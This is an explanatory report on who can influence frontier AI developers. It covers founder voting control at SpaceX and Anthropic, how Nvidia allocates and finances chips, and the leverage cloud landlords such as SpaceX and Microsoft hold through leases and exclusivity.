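The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they could not make the staff work for that person. If the staff had left, the board would still have had the model weights and contracts, but few people able to build the next model. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of their shares that depended on the company's high valuation.

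Altman did not get everything he wanted. He stayed off the board until an outside review ended in March 2024, and one of the directors who had dismissed him kept his seat. The review concluded that the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety. The case is therefore a poor guide to what employees would do if a board removed a chief executive over a specific danger it could explain to them.

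In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Elon Musk had told the chip maker to send 12,000 H100 chips reserved for Tesla to his social network X, which was working closely with xAI. In return, Tesla was to receive chips that X had ordered for later delivery. CNBC put the value of the delayed chips at more than $500 million. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on and that they would have sat in a warehouse.

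If that was true, the swap did Tesla little harm. It was also small by today's standards, since 12,000 H100s are about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic. But Musk owned only about 13% of Tesla, a public company whose shares each carried one vote, while he controlled X and xAI, which were private. He could make the exchange because he ran or owned every company receiving the chips and because Nvidia was willing to follow his instructions. Tesla's other shareholders learned of it from the press months later. Some of them sued him that month, alleging that he had diverted resources to xAI.

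A transfer of chips between X and xAI would now be within one company. xAI bought X in March 2025, SpaceX then bought xAI, and SpaceX's prospectus describes both purchases as transactions "between entities under common control". While the companies were separate, each had minority shareholders who could object if their company gave up chips on poor terms. Tesla remains separate, but Semafor noted speculation that SpaceX would buy it too.

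### The case for founder control

A founder with secure votes can refuse an offer that other directors would have to accept. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other considerations. A founder with a majority of the votes adds a second barrier, because a buyer cannot purchase shares and vote the directors out. Anthropic told investors that its structure makes unwanted mergers and bids harder, according to UA.News.

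Without this protection from takeover, a rival or a front company for a foreign state could try to obtain a frontier model's weights by buying control of the company on the stock market, although regulators might block the purchase.

Founder votes also let a company lose money on purpose. Tallarita expects that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, the share price will react and investors will press the company to reconsider. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help protect the founders from such pressure. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as he needed to be confident Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure.

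Investors do not seem to suffer either. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders' extra votes may not explain the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand them. Share prices are also a poor measure of how carefully a company handles a dangerous technology.

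The main reply is that votes that protect a careful founder would equally protect a reckless one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta for years resisted concerns about children's safety that shareholders raised at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Those shareholders could not outvote Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, though shareholders also often fail to change policy at companies where no founder controls the vote.

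Founder control also changes how someone could capture a company. Nobody can buy control of SpaceX on the open market, but anyone who persuaded or threatened Musk could influence the whole company. At Anthropic, the same approach would have to work on four of the seven founders to win an ordinary shareholder vote, and on all seven, plus other shareholders, to remove the trust. This makes Anthropic harder to capture than SpaceX, but the advantage is reduced because the founders are unlikely to vote independently. Two of them are siblings, and the group left OpenAI together in 2020.

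### What boards and staff can still stop

Directors at all these companies have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, and they can refuse to approve a plan or resign publicly. At SpaceX they can do little more than this, because Musk can replace most of them. At Anthropic a majority of the board could dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the directors the trust elects. The three directors who are certainly the trust's would need one more vote for a majority.

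Boards are less well placed to stop a particular use of a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, as Stokel-Walker describes it, but that power might not stop a few executives from using an unreleased model within the company, which is the more serious case if the worry is exclusive access. A board can also act only on what it knows, and executives with access to the weights may not need to ask the board before using them.

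Employees could notice such use sooner, and they can refuse to take part. The 2023 dispute suggests that they can defeat even a board with full legal authority when nearly all of them agree and another employer will hire them. But they were restoring a chief executive, and restraining one would be harder because individual employees would risk their jobs before they knew how many others would join them.

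They would also risk their shares. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. People with that much money still in the company have a strong reason not to damage its value, though those who have already sold enough to live on can afford to quit.

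Employees' threat to leave works only while the company needs them. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI. If that plan succeeds, a chief executive might continue developing models even after most researchers quit, provided the company still had its compute.

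## How can chip suppliers decide who gets compute?

AI developers and cloud companies can expand only as fast as they can get new chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has more orders than it can fill and does not raise prices enough to eliminate the excess demand. It therefore has to choose whom to supply first, and outsiders cannot see how it chooses. Nvidia also influences who can afford its chips by investing in its customers and guaranteeing some of their rents.

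### From lithography machine to server rack

Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how they are usually made. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Another company then assembles the parts into server racks. Several of these stages are chokepoints, with so few providers that one can hold up everyone downstream.

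The narrowest chokepoint is ASML, a Dutch company that supplies TSMC. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which are needed to print the finest layers of a chip. ASML could delay TSMC, and through it the whole industry, but it would struggle to single out one AI developer because the same machine prints chips for many customers.

TSMC can be more selective because it makes nearly all the advanced AI chips designed outside China, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and knows whose chips it is making. Patel cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would take up 60% of the capacity of TSMC's N3 production process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia is the largest customer for that process, so extra capacity for Nvidia increasingly means less for another AI chip designer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Patel that Nvidia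 and TSMC have no legal contract after almost thirty years of business, and that he trusts TSMC completely.

Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Any of them could delay a chip designer, but Nvidia has bought so much supply in advance that it may now be able to delay its rivals. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and multi-year memory agreements account for most of the latest increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. When Patel asked whether a competitor with a good chip could still get the memory to build it, Huang agreed that other companies would find it hard to match Nvidia's commitments.

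Nvidia is doing the same with packaging. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Kinsus, which makes the boards that chips are mounted on, will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

Server assembly is less concentrated. Nvidia made $27 billion, or 28% of its revenue, from direct customers based in Taiwan in the quarter to July 2026, according to its quarterly report. Many of these customers are probably server makers that sell the finished racks to cloud companies. An assembler can delay a particular buyer's order, but the buyer can usually turn to another assembler if Nvidia will supply it.

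Huang expects no supply-chain shortage to last more than two or three years, because suppliers expand once they believe the demand is real. Packaging was the main shortage until TSMC doubled its capacity several times. Patel replied that other guests had told him the opposite. Even two years is a long wait for a buyer, because the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold each year.

### Choosing among buyers

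Suppose a supplier can make 100 units of chips this quarter and three developers, A, B and C, order 50 each. The supplier keeps to its list price, so it has to turn away a third of the demand.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| First to order (A, then B, then C) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| First to order, but A's building is not ready | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If each developer already had 100 units, serving C last leaves it with 100 while A and B have 150 each. If nobody orders again, C gets its chips the next quarter, three months late. But if A and B order another 50 each every quarter and the supplier always serves them first, C gets nothing. After a year, A and B have 300 units each and C still has 100.

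At the rate the world's compute is growing, a developer that got no new chips for a year would have its share of that compute fall to about 38% of what it was. The developer could rent chips from someone else in the meantime, though probably at a higher price.

The supplier gives up money by not raising its price. Suppose it has 100 units to sell at $1 million each, and orders would fall to 100 units at $1.3 million. Each buyer who gets a unit at the list price receives something worth $300,000 more than it paid, or $30 million across all 100 units. The supplier can decide who receives that $30 million, and it could ask for favours in return, such as orders for its other products.

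Fortune (2024) described Nvidia's customers as players in a zero-sum game, in which each chip delivered to one puts the others at a disadvantage. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told investors on a call that year, "We allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024).

Huang gave Patel further details in 2026. He said that Nvidia forecasts demand with its customers, but a customer joins the queue only by placing a purchase order. Nvidia then fills orders on a first-come, first-served basis, though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre is not ready. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because he wants customers to be able to rely on a quoted price. He confirmed that he had dinner with "Larry and Elon", presumably Oracle's Larry Ellison and Elon Musk, but denied that they had begged him for chips, saying that they only had to place an order.

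Skipping a buyer with nowhere to plug in its chips makes sense, and Musk gave that reason for sending Tesla's chips to X. But Nvidia decides who is ready, and buyers cannot inspect the queue. Huang also has an obvious interest in describing the queue as fair, and thezvi warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang has proved an unreliable narrator.

Nvidia's accounts support what he said about prices. In November 2026 Colette Kress, the finance chief and then also interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders. Nvidia expected this to cut its gross margin from 74.8% to 71–72% in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia plans new prices for the following financial year. Higher prices would shrink the queue of buyers and leave Nvidia less free to choose among them.

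### Investments and guarantees

A place in the queue for chips is useless to a company that cannot pay for them or find a building to house them. Nvidia has become a large source of money for such companies. By July 2026 it held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had committed to buy another $25 billion.

The table gives the main deals of 2025 and 2026. The terms come from Nvidia's quarterly report, its November 2025 results, Patel's interview and press coverage. Nvidia (2025) announced both developers' deployment plans in the November results.

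| Partner | What Nvidia provides | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A reported investment of up to $30 billion | A plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| Anthropic | A reported investment of $10 billion | Anthropic's first use of Nvidia systems, initially 1 gigawatt |
| Groq, a chip designer | $20 billion | A non-exclusive licence to its technology; its chief executive and operating chief join Nvidia |
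| CoreWeave | A $2 billion investment and a reported backstop of up to $6.3 billion | Support for a cloud company built on Nvidia chips |
| Newer cloud companies | Promises to rent unsold capacity, worth $36 billion in July 2026 and $32 billion in October | Chip sales and, under some conditions, a share of the rental income |
| SB Energy, as OpenAI's landlord | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | A campus that hosts only Nvidia systems, with limited exceptions |
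| Hugging Face | About $12.9 billion to buy the company, with completion due in early 2027 | The main platform for sharing open AI models |

The largest commitment concerns a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will lease data centres to OpenAI for twenty years. The data centres will support about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The first of nine phases should open in the year ending January 2029.

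The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* compares the guarantee to the one behind a car lease. If OpenAI walked away, the landlord would look for another tenant or sell, and Nvidia would cover any shortfall below a promised value. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays. The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

In return, Nvidia keeps rival chips off nearly the whole campus, which is one of the world's largest data centres. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia also gains some control over who uses the site, since it could take over the lease, require the landlord to find a new tenant or start a sale.

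Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Critics worry that such deals create artificial demand, because Nvidia's money helps pay for its own chips. Kress told investors that the risk was limited because Nvidia could redirect its systems to other customers if a partner changed its plans (Fortune, 2026). This flexibility protects Nvidia's revenue and makes Nvidia less dependent on any one developer than that developer is on Nvidia.

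Under their agreements with Nvidia, newer cloud companies buy its hardware, and Nvidia commits, typically for six years, to rent whatever capacity they cannot sell. They can take the capacity back if another customer offers more. Nvidia's commitment should make it easier for them to borrow money, since lenders know that someone will pay to use the machines.

Huang told Patel that CoreWeave, one of these companies, would not exist without Nvidia's support, but he denied that Nvidia allocates scarce chips to keep such companies in business. Nvidia has a clear reason to want them to survive, because a cloud company without its own chips is likely to remain a customer, while Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

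Software ties buyers to Nvidia as well. Developers have written much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt it to run on other chips. Huang said Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI laboratory's software, so a laboratory that lost their help in a dispute with Nvidia could get less performance from chips it already had. The largest developers depend less on CUDA because they have the resources to write their own low-level code.

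### What competition authorities have found

Some customers have long suspected that Nvidia rewards loyalty. In 2024, employees of several customers told The Information they feared higher prices or smaller deliveries if their companies also bought rival chips, according to Capital Brief. DatacenterDynamics reported claims that Nvidia limited how many chips a customer could buy unless it bought other Nvidia products too. Microsoft reportedly worried that its chips would arrive later if it did not buy Nvidia's networking cables.

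If Nvidia keeps its queue secret, buyers can fear punishment even if it never punishes anyone. A buyer whose chips arrive late cannot tell whether it displeased Nvidia or just ordered after someone else, so staying loyal is the safe choice.

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since 2024. Its officials have considered whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. If it did, Nvidia used chip allocations to win other sales, much as the supplier in the example could. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* reports that an antitrust investigation was still open in November 2026, though its scope was unclear.

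The department is also examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal as a licence to avoid a merger review. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* cites two people who expect a fine at most and think the department may find no wrongdoing. Groq, a competitor of Nvidia, still sells cloud services, but its former leaders now work for Nvidia.

Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have asked about its "efforts to allocate supply". None has yet made a final finding on this. China's antitrust regulator came closest in September 2025, with a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded chips. Nvidia says US export controls required it to do so. If that is right, the case is about the US government's choice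 of who gets the best chips, and it is little evidence of how Nvidia allocates chips when it is free to choose.

### In-house chips and other counterweights

A large buyer can avoid Nvidia's queue by designing its own chips. Google has gone furthest. It is the largest owner of AI compute, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Google's in-house chips, called TPUs. Amazon also makes its own chips, called Trainium, while Meta and Microsoft make far fewer of their own. Anthropic runs mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI has agreed to buy chips from AMD and is developing its own.

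Huang dismissed the threat from in-house chips, telling Patel that Anthropic accounts for all the growth in both TPUs and Trainium. That is hard to believe of TPUs, since Google trains its own models on them. His argument about price is stronger. If a chip costs $30 to make, a 70% margin gives a price of $100. A company that designs its own chip still pays a partner such as Broadcom, whose margin Huang puts at 65%, so the price is about $86. The saving is only 14%, which a slightly slower chip would cancel. On these figures, security of supply may be a better reason than cost for designing a chip.

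In-house chips are made in the same TSMC factories as Nvidia's and need the same kind of memory, so they face the same chokepoints earlier in the supply chain. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who claims that a shortage of TPUs, Google's in-house chips, has forced Google to buy Nvidia's chips in large quantities. Google also has more reason than Nvidia to favour some customers over others, because it competes directly with Anthropic while supplying it with TPUs, whereas Nvidia mainly sells hardware.

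Big customers have some power over Nvidia too. Hyperscalers brought in 56% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and Nvidia could not easily replace one of them. Customers paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance during the first half of its financial year, twice as much as a year earlier. Paying early may help a buyer secure supply, although this favours rich companies.

Nvidia's interest in having many customers is probably the strongest protection for smaller buyers. If two or three customers bought all its chips, they could demand lower prices or switch to their own designs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he avoids picking winners and that when he invests in one developer of AI models, he invests in all of them. The company's stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic fit that policy.

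### Profit or influence over AI

The public evidence suggests that Nvidia has used its position mainly to make more money. The published terms of the Ohio guarantee restrict which chips the site may host, but not which models OpenAI trains there or whom it serves. Nvidia also supplies its rivals. According to Nvidia, Google was among the companies already running Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, when it entered full production. Nvidia would be unlikely to have supplied Google so early if it were trying to hold Google back in AI.

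Huang's main regret is also commercial. He told Patel that he had not understood how much money AI laboratories would need from their suppliers, and that he would not make that mistake again. Google and Amazon did invest early in Anthropic, which used their compute in return.

Nvidia's support for open models is the closest it comes to steering AI itself. It told investors that these models increase demand for its chips and that restrictions on them could hurt its business. It has committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity, partly to develop its own open models, and it is buying Hugging Face, the platform where most developers find open models. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that Huang has promised to keep the platform open to every company's chips. Nvidia's motive may be entirely commercial, but its support could still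 allow more people to download and alter capable models.

If Nvidia wanted to hold back a particular developer, it could do so only gradually. It has no physical control over chips once it has sold them, so the developer would keep the compute it had. The developer could also rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company, so Nvidia would have to pressure that company as well. Nvidia would lose sales, and Kress expects AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of its business next year. During a shortage, though, it would lose little, because another buyer would take the chips at the same price.

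## What power does a cloud provider have over an AI developer that rents from it?

A cloud provider can take away capacity that a developer is already using because it keeps physical control of the chips it rents out, whereas Nvidia loses that control when it sells its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are especially exposed because they rent nearly all their compute. The damage would depend mostly on how much notice the provider must give and how soon the developer could find other capacity. Whether a provider would want to cut off a developer depends on how easily it could replace the rent.

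### Six levers

A provider can put pressure on a developer in these ways:

- End the lease. The provider gives notice, the developer looks for other capacity, and the provider closes the account when the notice runs out. The threat is serious if finding a replacement takes longer than the notice period.
- Suspend the customer for breach. Cloud contracts usually forbid certain uses and let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the rules. The provider decides first whether there was a breach, and the customer can usually challenge the decision only afterwards.
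- Put its own needs first. A provider that also trains models can keep new chips for its own researchers, or take back rented ones when the contract allows.
- Raise the price. The provider can do this at renewal, or earlier if it can credibly threaten to end the lease.
- Watch the tenant's usage. The provider can see how many chips a developer is using and when. Encryption can hide the content of the work, but it does not hide a sudden increase in its scale.
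- Control the route to customers. Cloud companies also sell developers' models to their own business customers, so they can promote one model over another and see what buyers pay.

A provider can combine several of these powers. For example, if it can see that a tenant is using every chip it rents, it knows that a threat to end the lease would hurt the tenant.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In February 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that Anthropic's AI hated several groups of people, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's Memphis data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic was severely short of compute, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and its revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first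 quarter.

Musk explained that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make the company's AI good for humanity. SpaceX had also moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", a condition quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison.

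It is doubtful whether any contract contains this condition. The press release did not mention it, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed it or given a threshold for harm, so Musk alone could be left to judge harm. His votes give him almost complete control of SpaceX's board. Gene Munster, an investor interviewed in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He worried more about Musk's habit of changing his mind than about the wording of the condition.

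According to SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May, quoted by Willison (2026), either party could end the lease agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could do so for any reason, without having to show that Anthropic had harmed anyone. Musk's condition would give SpaceX extra power only if it allowed a faster exit or applied when the ordinary exit did not.

On 28 May Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease. According to CNA, he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, but that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed four days later, added an initial three months before either side could give 90 days' notice. Together these periods come to about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the same minimum term. The amendment put the rent at $1.25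 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two Colossus sites. Anthropic would keep ownership of its models and data, and SpaceX told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needed to.

The US securities regulator, the SEC, had meanwhile asked SpaceX whether it should publish the agreements themselves. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. It argued that if Anthropic left, the shortage of compute would make it easy to find other customers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this reply with the later filings. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since it wanted to keep the contracts private. But if the reply was accurate, SpaceX could threaten to end the lease, since doing so would cost it little.

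Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, showed that the two companies had since enlarged and extended the deal. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either side can again leave with 90 days' notice, so the agreements could end as early as about April and June 2027, close to the estimate in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

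Anthropic's new monthly payment to SpaceX is about two and a half times the old one, but Anthropic is also renting more capacity than in May. Outsiders don't know how much more, so they cannot tell whether it pays more per chip or whether SpaceX used its position to raise the price.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if states with newly elected Democratic governors slowed the building of data centres, SpaceX could end the lease and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price. Anthropic, he said, would have little choice but to accept. Musk answered that the termination clause could also work against SpaceX, whose income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

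Anthropic could not easily pay such a price. Twice the full rent would be $6.2 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of $5.65 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, before its stock-market listing raised another $81 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay double the rent for a while, and might do so if it had no other way to serve its customers, but over a longer period it would have a strong reason to move.

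No one has reported a notice to cancel. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, circulated on 11 November, suggested the lease would end by mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he said Anthropic had told him it was extremely likely to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out that this was not an order, and Anthropic has not announced one.

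### A hypothetical hold-up

An invented example shows roughly what a short notice period could cost. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month, its revenue is proportional to its computing capacity, and it rents 25% of that capacity from one cloud provider. The provider must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing the capacity, but the developer would need 270 days to replace it.

On the day it receives notice, the developer starts looking. It loses the capacity after three months and gets a replacement after nine, so it goes six months without a quarter of its compute. In general, if *s* is the landlord's share of the developer's capacity, *R* the developer's monthly revenue, *T* the number of months it needs to find a replacement and *N* the months of notice, then

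lost revenue = *s* × *R* × (*T* − *N*),

or zero if the notice is at least as long as the search. Here this is 0.25 × $5 billion × 6, or $7.5 billion. The developer would not rationally give up more than this to keep the lease.

| Notice | Time without the capacity | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | $11.25 billion |
| 90 days | 6 months | $7.5 billion |
| 180 days | 3 months | $3.75 billion |
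| 270 days | None | None |

The actual concession would probably be smaller. The developer would stop paying rent when the lease ended, so at $1 billion a month it would save $6 billion over six months and be only $1.5 billion worse off. The landlord would also lose rent if it could not find a new tenant immediately, which would make its threat less believable. But customers who left during the shortage might never come back, and the example leaves out that loss.

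A cloud provider that threatens to withdraw computing capacity could ask for concessions other than money, such as delaying a model or giving the provider early access to one. Some of these concessions might cost the developer only a few hundred million dollars, so it could be better off agreeing than losing the capacity. This kind of hold-up would give the provider influence over AI through a commercial lease, and the public might see only that the developer had changed a policy.

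The example's weakest assumption is that revenue falls in proportion to capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. A developer with a similar split that lost a quarter of its compute could use research chips to serve customers and keep most of its revenue, if its software ran on the remaining chips. Its research would slow, which could be worse than losing revenue for a company trying to stay at the frontier. Anthropic says that customer demand already exceeds its available compute, so it has no idle chips to replace any it lost.

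The 25% share is plausible. If Anthropic had added only Colossus 1 to the compute that Epoch AI estimates it was using in December 2025, SpaceX would have supplied about a fifth of the total. Both the SpaceX lease and the rest of Anthropic's capacity have grown since then, and the current share is not public.

### Suppliers with several roles

Most of Anthropic's promised spending is with companies that cannot leave as easily as SpaceX can, but that have more ways to influence Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, supply it with compute, sell its Claude models to their own customers, buy those models for themselves and develop competing ones. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic told investors these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its interests.

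Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. The two companies kept about 16% of the revenue from these sales in 2025. Anthropic's cloud partners were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million its customers owed at the end of 2025, so a dispute with one of them could delay Anthropic's income as well as its compute.

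Anthropic warned that the cloud companies selling its products can also see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they try to sell them. Google, for example, could learn which types of customer were moving to Claude and offer them its own Gemini models at a discount. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists other ways a cloud company could favour its own models, such as giving them a better position in its catalogue or connecting them more closely to its other services.

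Companies must list such risks in a prospectus even if they think them unlikely, and Anthropic did not report that any partner had acted in this way. It presented the partnerships mainly as an advantage, because they give it access to sales networks it could hardly build alone. If one partner stopped selling Claude, Anthropic could keep some of that partner's customers by supplying them directly, since it already has its own contracts with them.

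The long-term contracts give Anthropic some protection, but they also bind it. It must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It also owes Microsoft $31.4 billion by May 2033, and can cancel that contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

Under these terms, a supplier would lose little revenue by giving Anthropic mediocre service, as long as it did not break the contract. The terms do not guarantee that Anthropic will get its capacity on time, or show when a supplier may suspend it. Anthropic warned that its suppliers' compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

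### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $54.6 billion to more than $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from the date and from what each figure includes.

Reuters gives the first two totals in the table below, and CNA gives the third, from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The public version of 26 October left the overall figure blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains, so journalists added up the individual deals. Fortune's sum, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* repeats, left out several deals. Financial Express reports the figure Anthropic gave in an amended prospectus in November, and IBTimes UK reports the slightly higher one in the amendment of 10 November.

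| Date | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $54.6 billion | Non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments |
| Early 2026 | More than $417 billion | Long-term commitments, covering 3.5 gigawatts |
| Confidential draft, reported in September 2026 | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners, some of them cancellable |
| Fortune, October 2026 | $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
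| MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | About $800 billion | Firm and potential spending in the individual deals |
| 30 September 2026, published in November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |
| Amendment of 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion | Apparently the same |

The $518 billion total can be reconstructed from individual commitments. Those to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip supplier Broadcom, come to $413.7 billion. A maximum of $84.5 billion for SpaceX, as the deal then stood, and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD bring the total to $518.2 billion. The $413.7 billion is 80% of this total, the same share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

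It is unclear how much of the enlarged SpaceX deal, which either side can cancel, is included in the $895.4 billion. That figure is therefore a good measure of Anthropic's plans, but not of how much any one supplier could demand if Anthropic tried to leave.

Anthropic will need to grow quickly to pay for the compute it has agreed to buy. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If growth fell short, Anthropic would have to ask its suppliers for easier terms, and they could ask for something in return, which would give them leverage even if they never threatened to cut off service.

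### Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI

OpenAI's early contracts gave one provider even more control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI then could not expand faster than Microsoft was willing to build, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception. Microsoft could slow OpenAI down by spending less on new data centres, without breaking a contract or threatening anyone.

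The New York Times reported in October 2024 that some OpenAI staff complained that Microsoft gave them too little compute, and said Microsoft would be to blame if another company was first to build AI that matched the human brain. By then Microsoft had allowed OpenAI to use Oracle's servers.

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new contract for capacity before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI negotiated an end to exclusivity without ending the relationship, though Microsoft may not have resisted very hard, since letting others build for OpenAI spared it some of the cost and risk.

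### Cut-offs that have happened

No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer, but cloud companies have suspended other customers, some with very little warning.

In January 2021, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon gave about a day's notice and said Parler could not or would not remove posts encouraging violence. It had sent Parler dozens of examples over the previous weeks. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Amazon replied that it could act at once when a customer broke its terms, and a federal judge refused to order it to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host.

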